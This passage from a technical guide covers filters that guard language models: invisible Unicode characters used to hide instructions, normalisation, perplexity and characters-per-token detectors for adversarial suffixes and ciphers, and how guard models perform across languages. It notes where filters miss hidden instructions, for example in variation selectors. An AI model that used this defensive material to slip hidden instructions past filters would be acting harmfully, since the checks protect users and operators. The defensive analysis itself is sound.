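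AWS provides sample code in Java and Python that deletes the tag characters and passes the rest of the message to the model. The Java version repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one hidden character can join the two halves of another.

AWS acknowledges that removing tag characters may turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags before they reach the model. This loss is small, since no language needs tags for its spelling. A filter could avoid it by keeping those three exact flag sequences and deleting every other tag.

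However, the Java code deletes more than AWS mentions. When it checks for stray halves of characters, it tests only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also removes 2,048 rare Chinese characters (U+2D800 to U+2DFFF) and the symbols of SignWriting, a script for sign languages. The Python version does not have this fault.

AWS also describes how to block messages containing tag characters instead of cleaning them. Developers can define these characters as a "denied topic" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service, with a description and sample phrases. AWS advises them to test this option for false positives on their expected traffic.

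They have good reason to test it. One of the two suggested topics gives five samples of supposed tag characters, but all five are variation selectors, which some Japanese names need. A filter that followed the samples closely could block those names.

Cisco's suggested detection rule has a similar problem. It reports a message if a byte pattern occurs more than ten times. Two England flag emojis contain twelve tag characters, enough to trigger the rule. The pattern also matches many variation selectors.

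### Variation selectors

A variation selector indicates which form of the preceding character to display. One selector turns a plain heart symbol into a coloured emoji. Others choose between forms of a Chinese character, which matters most for Japanese names. For example, the Tokyo ward of Katsushika and the city of Katsuragi officially use different forms of 葛. Traditional Mongolian has its own selectors for letter shapes.

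If a filter deletes variation selectors, the text usually stays readable, but a name may appear in the wrong form. Leaving all of them in place is also risky, because people have used long runs of them to hide text from readers.

A filter can tell most of these uses apart because Unicode publishes lists of valid combinations. It can keep a selector if it forms a listed pair with the character directly before it, and delete all others. In a run of selectors, at most the first will then remain.

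### Rules that delete whole categories

Some libraries apply much broader rules. Protect AI's *Invisible Text Scanner*, part of the LLM Guard library, removes every character in four Unicode categories, according to its documentation:

- **Format characters** include the tags, but also the joining and direction controls. Khmer writers lose the zero-width spaces that they put between words so that lines can break. The category even has visible members, such as the sign ۝ that marks the end of a verse in the Quran.
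- **Control characters** include line breaks and tabs.
- **Private-use characters** have no standard meaning, but some communities use them for letters that Unicode lacks.
- **Unassigned characters** depend on the age of the software. Unicode added Garay, a script for the Wolof language, in 2024. A program with older character data would delete every letter of a message written in it.

The scanner also misses text hidden in variation selectors. Unicode classifies the selectors as nonspacing marks, the same category as many accents, so a rule based on these four categories leaves them in place. Such a rule would damage the Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words above and still let through a hidden instruction written in variation selectors. The AWS rule also misses that instruction, but it leaves all three words intact.

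PromptShield, a smaller library, reports invisible characters instead of deleting them automatically. Its list includes the ZWNJ and ZWJ along with tags, zero-width spaces and two blank Korean characters. It rates their presence alone as low severity and advises developers to remove them "unless they are intentionally required". A developer who doesn't read Persian or Sinhala has no easy way to tell whether they are required.

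Displaying invisible characters better would help human reviewers. The Unicode Consortium recommends that code editors offer to show them with small markers that preserve their effect on the text. The editor should preferably not mark a joining control that has its intended visible effect. A moderation tool could do the same, so that reviewers notice a ZWNJ in the middle of an English word but not one in ordinary Persian.

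### Normal forms

Unicode can represent some text in more than one way, and normalisation rewrites it so that equivalent versions match. NFC combines letters and accents into single characters where it can. NFKC does the same and also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of simpler ones, such as circled numbers and decorative letters.

| Sample | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
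| Vietnamese "Việt", typed with separate accents (6 code points) | "Việt" (4 code points) | Same as NFC |
| Arabic ﷺ, a blessing on the Prophet | Unchanged | صلى الله عليه وسلم (18 characters) |
| Japanese ㏣, "the fourth of the month" | Unchanged | 4日 |
| Japanese ﾃｽﾄ, "test" in half-width letters | Unchanged | テスト |
| Thai น้ำ, "water" | Unchanged | The last vowel becomes two characters |

NFC is the safer default. Without it, a word list will miss a Vietnamese word typed in a different form from the one listed. NFC occasionally changes how text looks, because it replaces some old-style characters in Japanese names with modern forms. It also changes the stored form of some Hindi and Bengali letters, so the developer must normalise the word list as well.

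NFKC undoes more disguises. It turns decorative mathematical letters, which checks for mixed scripts miss, into plain ones. But neither normalisation form replaces a Cyrillic а with a Latin a.

NFKC also changes the meaning of some text. It changes 10² to 102, and the circled numbers ①② to 12. It also splits a Thai vowel found in common words such as "do" and "water", so these words no longer match a word list in normal Thai spelling. These errors matter less if the filter uses NFKC only for matching and converts its word list too.

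A stricter version, NFKC_Casefold, also removes differences between capital and small letters and deletes invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium recommends it for identifiers where spoofing is the main concern, such as top-level domain names. In a Persian message, it would again turn "a letter" into "names of".

### Accents and combining marks

Some filters strip accents so that "café" matches "cafe", or to clean up text buried under piles of marks. The usual method separates letters from their marks and deletes every nonspacing mark. In English this changes little, but in many other languages the marks distinguish one word from another:

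| Language | Original words | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | फूल (flower) | फल (fruit) |
| Hindi | मैं (I) and में (in) | म for both |
| Thai | ป่า (forest) and ป้า (aunt) | ปา (throw) for both |
| Vietnamese | đủ (enough) and đụ (a vulgar word for sex) | đu (swing) for both |

In the Vietnamese example, a filter that strips accents from both messages and its word list will flag the everyday word for "enough". If it strips only the messages, it will miss the vulgar word. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because many Vietnamese speakers leave out accents in casual messages, but stripping accents also makes messages ambiguous that were written with them.

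Unicode classifies some Hindi vowel signs as nonspacing marks and others as spacing marks. The usual method removes only the nonspacing marks, so a Hindi word can lose some of its vowels and keep others.

Limiting the number of consecutive marks prevents the piles without this damage. For email display names, the Unicode Consortium allows at most four nonspacing marks in a row and forbids the same mark twice in succession. Ordinary Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese stay within this limit. Biblical Hebrew with all its signs and Tibetan spellings of Sanskrit words come closer to it, so a filter should remove only the surplus marks, not the whole message.

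### The narrowest rule for each class

The last column lists the people whose text would suffer if a filter deleted or replaced the whole class.

| Characters | Known abuse | Narrowest rule | Who a broader rule affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining controls | Splitting words, encoding hidden text | Keep them in contexts A1, A2 and B, the Bengali sequence and valid emoji; delete the rest | Writers of Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and Bengali; emoji users |
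| Zero-width spaces | Splitting words | Ignore them when matching; keep single ones between words in scripts written without spaces | Mainly Khmer writers |
| Direction controls | Showing readers a different order from the one a filter checks | Delete overrides and controls inside words; close any left open | Writers of Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Urdu |
| Tag characters | Hiding instructions | Delete all except the three exact flag sequences | Users of the English, Scottish and Welsh flags |
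| Variation selectors | Hiding instructions | Keep only those that form a listed pair with the character before them | People with certain Japanese names, writers of traditional Mongolian, emoji users |
| Combining marks | Burying text under piles of marks | Remove marks beyond four in a row and immediate repeats | Writers of Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and many other languages |
| Decorative and other variant characters | Evading word lists | Apply NFKC only to a copy for matching | Writers of Thai, Arabic and Japanese; anyone who writes powers such as 10² |

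## Blocking text that a language model finds improbable

Character rules don't catch jumbles of ordinary letters, such as a message in cipher or the random-looking strings that some automated attacks append to a harmful request. Statistical filters look for this kind of text by measuring how improbable a text is under a language model, or how many tokens it takes. Both measures depend on how the tokeniser splits the script, and developers have calibrated the filters mostly on English.

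### How perplexity is calculated

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if each token were a choice among five equally likely ones. The simplest filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt exceeds a cut-off.

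In a long prompt, ordinary text can mask a short garbled passage. Suppose 90 tokens each have a probability of 0.2 and ten garbled ones each have a probability of 0.0001. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 11, but the garbled passage alone has one of 10,000. Windowed filters therefore score short stretches of the prompt and use the highest score. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) split prompts into consecutive blocks of ten tokens. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) moved a ten-token window along one token at a time, so that a block boundary could not divide a garbled passage.

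A window can also isolate a Hindi phrase in an English message, so that the surrounding English no longer dilutes the phrase's score. How much text fits in a window depends on the tokeniser. At the rates Regmi and colleagues measured for Nepali, ten tokens hold about two words under the letters-only rule and about six under the rule that accepts vowel signs. A 50-word Nepali message would therefore contain about 230 sliding windows under the first rule and 70 under the second, and one high-scoring window is enough to block the message.

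Character-level perplexity uses the same sum but divides it by the number of characters instead of tokens. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) uses this version because tokenisers may split a rare character into several byte tokens. Once the first is known, the others are easy to predict, which lowers the average per token.

### The same text can score high or low

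The following table compares a three-byte character, which takes one token per byte, with a six-letter English word, which takes one token in total.

| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity per token | Per byte | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One three-byte character | 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 123 |
| One six-letter word | 0.01 | 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With a cut-off of 50, a per-token filter would flag the English word and pass the other character, while a per-character filter would do the reverse. The two texts are almost equally improbable as a whole, so which writer gets blocked depends only on whether the filter measures improbability per token or per character.

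Dividing a text's improbability score by its length in bytes doesn't make scores comparable across scripts, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives one byte per character for basic Latin, two or three for Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari, and three or four for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A developer who borrows a cut-off also has to check its unit. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that several published results labelled "per character" are actually per byte. The two units are nearly the same in English, but most Devanagari characters take three bytes.

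*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much the choice of unit affects scores. It compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same sentences. Perplexity per token fell as the number of tokens rose, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Scores per byte and per character also fell with length (−0.94 and −0.81), and Chinese, which uses few characters per sentence, scored worst on both. Only the undivided total for a whole sentence showed no significant correlation with length.

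A filter can't rely on such totals, because a live message arrives without translations to compare it with. Its model will also handle some languages better than others, a difference the study deliberately ruled out. If a script was absent from the model's training data, the tokeniser breaks the text into bytes, and the perplexity per token can be artificially low. A per-token filter might then pass garbled text in that script as readily as ordinary text. A developer can't tell from the script alone whether a filter will flag too much or too little, and so has to test it on real messages.

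### Setting the cut-off from harmless text

To get a false-positive rate of 1%, a developer scores a sample of harmless messages and sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile, so that 1% of them score higher. The rate holds only for messages like those in the sample. Suppose the sample has 990 English messages and ten Amharic ones, and the Amharic messages score highest. The filter will flag all ten and no English ones, so the false-positive rate is 1% overall, as intended, but 100% for Amharic. Separate cut-offs for each language could prevent this if the filter identifies languages reliably.

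A cut-off set on a small sample is fragile even in one language. Mura and colleagues allowed 0.5% false positives on 600 harmless prompts, so their cut-off depended on three prompts. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that used the lowest cut-off at which all the original samples passed. This choice guarantees a false-positive rate of zero on those samples, so that rate is little guide to how often the filter would block other people's text.

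### Tests of perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues instead set their cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in plain English. By design, the filter passes all of those requests and targets only the strings that attackers add to them. It caught nearly every such string. When the attack software also aimed for low perplexity, almost all its prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With that change, the attack worked no better than making the request without an added string.

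Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, an English test set. Averaged over five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco, so the choice of scoring model made a large difference even in English. They considered it untenable to drop about one harmless prompt in ten, and suggested passing high-scoring prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

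*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter against instructions hidden in the emails and calendar entries that an assistant processes. The researchers set the cut-off at 1% false positives, a rate they already considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because it used natural language. The filter did much better against strings of random-looking tokens. In tests on an earlier Gemini version, it caught about 90% of them using a 20-token window at the same false-positive rate. Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false alarms.

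In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a perplexity detector failed even more clearly on fluent attacks, such as role-play scenarios. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. The records come from only 100 prompts, each combined with six models and five cut-offs. A separate token-ratio rule filtered 803 records (26.76%). The audit did not run this rule on harmless prompts, which it might filter just as often, so the figure does not show that the rule gives useful protection.

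Perplexity is a poor defence against a change of language. A harmful request in fluent Hindi or Swahili poses the same problem as a fluent role-play. If the scoring model predicts text in that language well, the request will get a low perplexity score and pass. If it predicts the language badly, the request may score high, but so may harmless messages in that language.

Al-Lawati and colleagues calibrated a character-level filter on 735 real user prompts from OASST1, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the cut-off set for 1% false positives, the filter flagged eight of these prompts. It also flagged all 805 attack strings made mostly of rare characters from several scripts, and 67.9% of 293 more natural-looking attack prompts in clumsy English. At 5% false positives, it flagged 94.2% of the clumsy English prompts.

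These figures allow a rough estimate for Chinese. The real prompts had a median character-level perplexity of 1.9, and the clumsy English prompts 3.6. The stricter filter flagged more than half of the clumsy prompts, so its cut-off must be below 3.6. If the Chinese translation of a typical harmless prompt has a third as many characters, and the model assigns both versions the same total probability, the translation's perplexity per character is 1.9 cubed, or about 6.9, and the filter blocks it. A developer whose users write in Chinese should test such a cut-off on real Chinese prompts before adopting it, since these may score differently.

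| Test | Harmless text | Language of that text | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | AlpacaEval instructions | English | 6.3% whole-prompt, 8.9% windowed |
| Mura and colleagues | 600 prompts from Alpaca, UltraChat and OpenOrca | Mainly English | Set at 0.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Harmless emails | Not specified | Set at 1% |
| Pratap and colleagues | None | None | Not measured |
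| Al-Lawati and colleagues | 735 OASST1 prompts | Not specified | Set at 1% or 5% |

### Counting characters per token

Another kind of filter takes less compute because it uses only the tokeniser. Tokenisers store common strings as single tokens, so enciphered English splits into more and shorter tokens than ordinary English. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character English passage that takes 128 tokens on GPT-4o's tokeniser (4.8 characters per token), but 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token) when written in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

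Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, tested this filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The filter flagged any text with fewer characters per token than a set cut-off. The best cut-offs were between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokeniser, and the filter sorted at least 99% of the texts correctly. Even if every error was a harmless prompt, the false-positive rate in English would be no more than about 2%. In their tests on three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate the original prompts from the encoded ones.

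They also report that the separation drops sharply for Chinese and Arabic. Simple arithmetic suggests that other languages would fare badly too:

- **Chinese:** Most words have only one or two characters, so ordinary text would usually fall below 2.69 even if every word were a single token.
- **Nepali:** Under the letters-only rule, नेपाली averages at most one character per token.
- **Amharic:** At six tokens per word, the low end of the range given earlier for most tokenisers, the average word would need about 16 characters to pass.
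- **African languages in Latin letters:** Some take as many as four tokens per word, so their average word would need about 11 characters.

Zychlinski and Kainan also propose a sliding-window version of the filter for messages that are only partly disguised. Their example uses a window of five tokens. With a letters-only tokeniser, a single Nepali word in an English sentence could fill that window and trigger the filter.

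One proposed remedy adds GPT-2's tokeniser, which handles non-Latin text badly. It splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens. Most of these are fragments of characters, but each decodes to at least one symbol, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original text. For English, the two lengths are equal. A filter can use this difference to recognise non-Latin text and apply the characters-per-token cut-off only to the rest.

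This would spare ordinary Chinese and Arabic but leave disguised text in those scripts unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test such text, because they saw no concrete evidence of how often attacks that use it succeed. The remedy also sorts messages by script, not language, so the filter would still apply a cut-off chosen for English to Swahili and romanised Hindi, which use basic Latin letters. Romanised Hindi is at particular risk because its irregular spelling tends to produce short tokens.

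### Gibberish and language-identification filters

A gibberish detector is a classifier trained to label text as meaningful or nonsensical. Protect AI's LLM Guard library includes one. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* describes using it on full prompts, including the system's own instructions and an example, to catch nonsensical trigger phrases. How such a classifier treats a harmless message in Amharic or romanised Hindi depends on whether its training examples included similar text. Putting long English instructions before the message may also change the result, so a test should use the same input format as the live system.

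Language-identification filters block messages in unsupported languages, or messages whose language the software cannot determine. They can stop a harmful request in a language that the safeguards don't cover, but they also block everyone else who writes in that language. The software is most likely to mislabel short, romanised and mixed-language messages.

No one appears to have published false-positive rates by language for perplexity, gibberish or language-identification filters on ordinary chatbot messages. The closest parallel is research on detectors of AI-written text, many of which also use perplexity but flag text that is too predictable rather than too improbable. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) cites a Stanford study in which such detectors wrongly flagged more writing by non-native English speakers, who may keep closer to standard sentence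 patterns. Turnitin, which sells a detector that the Stanford study did not include, reported no such bias in its product on longer texts.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) tested another detector on languages that are poorly represented in web data. The detector rarely misclassified human writing as machine text, but it often classified machine text as human. Writers of those languages were therefore fairly safe from false accusations, but they might be less safe from a prompt filter that blocks improbable text.

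## Comparing false alarms and missed harm fairly across languages

Published error rates by language are scarce, so a developer with multilingual users will usually have to measure them. But a fair filter can look unfair if there are too few test sentences or if they are harder in one language than in another.

Sabadin and colleagues, whose Arabic results appeared earlier, set out a protocol for such comparisons and tried it on five openly available systems. They have commercial ties, but others can check their figures because they used public test sentences and released each system's output for every sentence.

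### Choosing the test sentences

Under the protocol, native speakers write or check the test sentences in every language. Machine translation is cheaper, but tests that rely on it only measure how a filter handles translated text, and translation can change the harm. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which translated English safety tests into five Indian languages, reports that some kinds of harm stayed almost unchanged while others became distorted or disappeared. If a translated threat no longer threatens anyone, a filter may be right to let it through.

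Each harmful sentence should also have a harmless counterpart with similar wording, so that a filter can't score well just by reacting to certain words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an English test suite built this way after interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems mistake people who condemn abuse for people who commit it, so the suite includes sentences like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" alongside sentences that do call the group disgusting. Its 3,728 test cases cover 29 kinds of hateful or harmless statement.

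The two sentences can be identical. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless when it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They found no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so their own experiment covers only hate speech.

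*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the English suite to ten more languages. One native-speaking expert per language adapted the English sentences, replacing idioms and slurs that had no direct equivalent. The Arabic is Egyptian, and the Hindi is written in Latin letters. Most of the 36,582 cases come from templates, sentences with a gap for the name of a group.

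Adapting the sentences makes them more natural but less comparable. Röttger and colleagues warn that comparisons between the languages are "not strictly like-for-like". A filter might do worse in Polish partly because the Polish expert wrote harder sentences.

A cheaper compromise is to have native speakers correct machine translations. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate 655 templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Two native speakers per language then edited or replaced the results. Three native speakers labelled each test case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Of the twelve models they tested without further training, eight scored lowest in Tagalog and four in Thai. The scores are F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number, so they don't show whether Tagalog speakers face more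 false alarms or more missed hate.

The protocol has several other requirements:

- **Harm without marked words.** The test includes harmful sentences without slurs or profanity and reports them separately.
- **Romanised and mixed-language text.** The test includes these wherever people write that way. Existing suites cover them unevenly. Ng and colleagues left code-switching for later work, while *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi suite, has six kinds of multilingual test. Every model that its developers tried did very poorly on them.
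- **Information about the labels.** The report states who labelled the sentences, how they relate to the community and how they settled disagreements.
- **Fresh sentences.** Developers keep the test sentences out of training data and replace them regularly, because the words that carry harm change.

### Separating a bad cut-off from a bad model

For each language, the protocol calls for the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the number of cases behind each. Both rates depend on the filter's cut-off, unlike a third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

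Balanced accuracy is also useful. It averages the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. PolyGuard caught 99.3% of the hateful English sentences and passed 39.3% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69. Its English AUC was 0.87, so a different cut-off would do better. In Arabic, its balanced accuracy was 0.58 and its AUC only 0.59, so moving the cut-off would probably help little, and Arabic users need a better model.

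A low AUC could also mean that the sentences are hard for anyone to label. Sabadin and colleagues therefore compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. The comparison is valid because AUC equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no decision. Comparing against native speakers also partly corrects for differences in difficulty between languages, since harder sentences should lower the human score too.

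This standard is only as reliable as the annotators' labels. The French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful, and their balanced accuracy was only 0.70, against 0.99 in English. Sabadin and colleagues take this to mean that the French sentences are contested. In Röttger and colleagues' multilingual suite, most annotators disagreed with the expert's label on 21.2% of the French cases but only 0.7% of the Italian ones. Their experts reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most arose because annotators had not followed the guidelines. On either explanation, matching the French annotators does not show that a model reads French well.

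### Why the best-minus-worst gap misleads

The gap between the highest and lowest error rates across languages is a natural but flawed summary of unfairness, because it will almost always be positive even if the filter treats every language equally.

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the test has 100 cases per language. The observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The expected gap is therefore 9.2 points, although no language is worse served than any other. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the expected gap for other test sizes, in percentage points:

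| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Quadrupling the number of cases only halves the gap. Adding languages widens it, so a developer who tests twenty languages will look less fair than one who tests five.

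Bootstrap intervals, the usual way to express uncertainty, don't solve the problem. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the test data and computes the gap in each. In the simulations, the intervals never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have included it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

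1. Mark each case as an error or a correct decision, and compute the observed gap between languages.
2. Shuffle these outcomes among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same.
3. Compute the gap again.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The average gap is what chance alone would produce.
5. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

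If many cases come from one template, the shuffle should move them together. A filter that misclassifies one version will tend to misclassify the others, so they aren't independent evidence.

A developer who wants to use every language's result, not just the two extremes, can measure the variance between them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that chance inflates the variance too, but by a known amount:

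corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

In the example of ten languages, the sampling variance is 3² = 9, so an observed variance of 9 suggests no real difference between the languages. A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a correction about twice as large, because resampling adds noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally served groups of 50 cases. Ordinary bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, while intervals with the double correction included it in 99.7% of runs.

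### Intervals and sample sizes

None of these summaries tells a user how badly the filter performs in their own language. For that, the protocol calls for the error rate in the worst-served language, with a 95% Wilson interval. If a filter makes errors on a share p of n cases, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The simpler textbook interval shrinks to nothing when there are no errors, as if the developer had proved that errors never happen. The Wilson interval does not. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test that put 75 machine-translated prompts per language to a small open model and counted unsafe replies. Applying the formula to three of the six languages gives:

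| Language | Unsafe replies out of 75 | Observed rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |

The intervals for Tagalog and Swahili overlap so much that the test can't show which of them is worse off. But the five languages other than English, taken together, had 35 unsafe replies out of 375, and a difference from English that large would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = 0.0013).

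Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how many cases a test needs. If the error rate is 10% in most languages, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per language. These numbers are almost the same for tests covering 5, 10 or 20 languages.

The required sample sizes apply to harmful and harmless cases separately, so a test of ten languages needs about 4,000 cases to detect a false-alarm or missed-harm rate that is 10 points worse, and 16,000 to detect one that is 5 points worse. It needs more if the cases share templates or if error rates are higher. Sampling variance is almost three times as large at an error rate near 50% as at 10%.

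### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran their experiment on HateCheck and its multilingual successor. For each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as people condemning a hateful remark. They also used 138 to 145 sentences of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The five systems were:

- **A keyword list.** This was HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages that its makers built largely by translating an Italian one. The researchers removed very common words such as "people".
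- **A toxicity classifier.** Its fourteen training languages include eight of the eleven tested, but not Dutch, Polish or Portuguese.
- **Qwen3Guard in two sizes.** These guard models have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their developers report coverage of 119 languages.
- **PolyGuard.** This guard model has 7 billion parameters, and its training covered all eleven languages in the test.

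Like PolyGuard, the two Qwen3Guard models were tested outside their intended task, because the researchers presented the hate speech as a user's request to a chatbot. The results are therefore better evidence of differences between languages than of how often these models would fail in normal use.

Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed. For the guard models, the first figures mostly come from a random sample of about 418 sentences.

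| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
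| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
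| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The keyword list flagged only 4.3% of harmless Arabic sentences, against 52.7% in English, but it also missed every implicitly hateful Arabic sentence. A platform that published only false-positive rates could present Arabic speakers as among its best-treated users. The list flagged no romanised Hindi sentences, harmful or harmless, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test sentences are in Latin letters.

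In romanised Hindi, each of the three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed more hate than in any other language. Their low false-alarm rates therefore make them look better than they are. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi, so the problem is in the guard models, not the language.

A different model can make the opposite error on romanised Hindi. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues tested a model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. It caught 85% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, its best result in any of the ten languages tested, but it also wrongly flagged 60% of the positive statements about protected groups, more than in any other language. A developer therefore can't assume from an earlier test which error a new filter will make.

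Across the eleven languages, the keyword list missed less hate where it flagged more harmless text (a rank correlation of −0.91). Both rates depended mainly on how many words the list had for a language. Names of groups, such as "gay", produced false alarms and most of the correct detections. When the researchers put the very common words back, the English miss rate fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but the false alarm rate rose from 52.7% to 70.2%.

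The classifier showed a similar pattern (−0.73) for a different reason. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French but 0.83 in Portuguese, and the researchers used a cut-off of 0.5 for both. It missed 54.3% of hateful sentences in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Separate cut-offs could even out these errors, but the classifier barely distinguished hateful sentences from harmless ones in either language (its AUC was close to chance in both).

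### Larger models did not help every language

The following table compares each system's AUC with the native speakers' balanced accuracy. The keyword list gives no scores, so its figures are also balanced accuracy.

| System | Range in the other nine languages | Arabic | Hindi (romanised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.43–0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
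| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.59–0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.77–0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.77–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.70–0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the human standard is doubtful.

Moving from the smaller Qwen3Guard to the larger one cut the average miss rate from 33% to 24%, but the miss rate rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic and from 72.1% to 77.1% in romanised Hindi. A developer who looked only at the average might not notice that speakers of these two languages were less protected.

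The permutation test shows which differences between languages are larger than chance would produce. All figures are percentage points:

| System | False-positive gap | Expected by chance | Miss-rate gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
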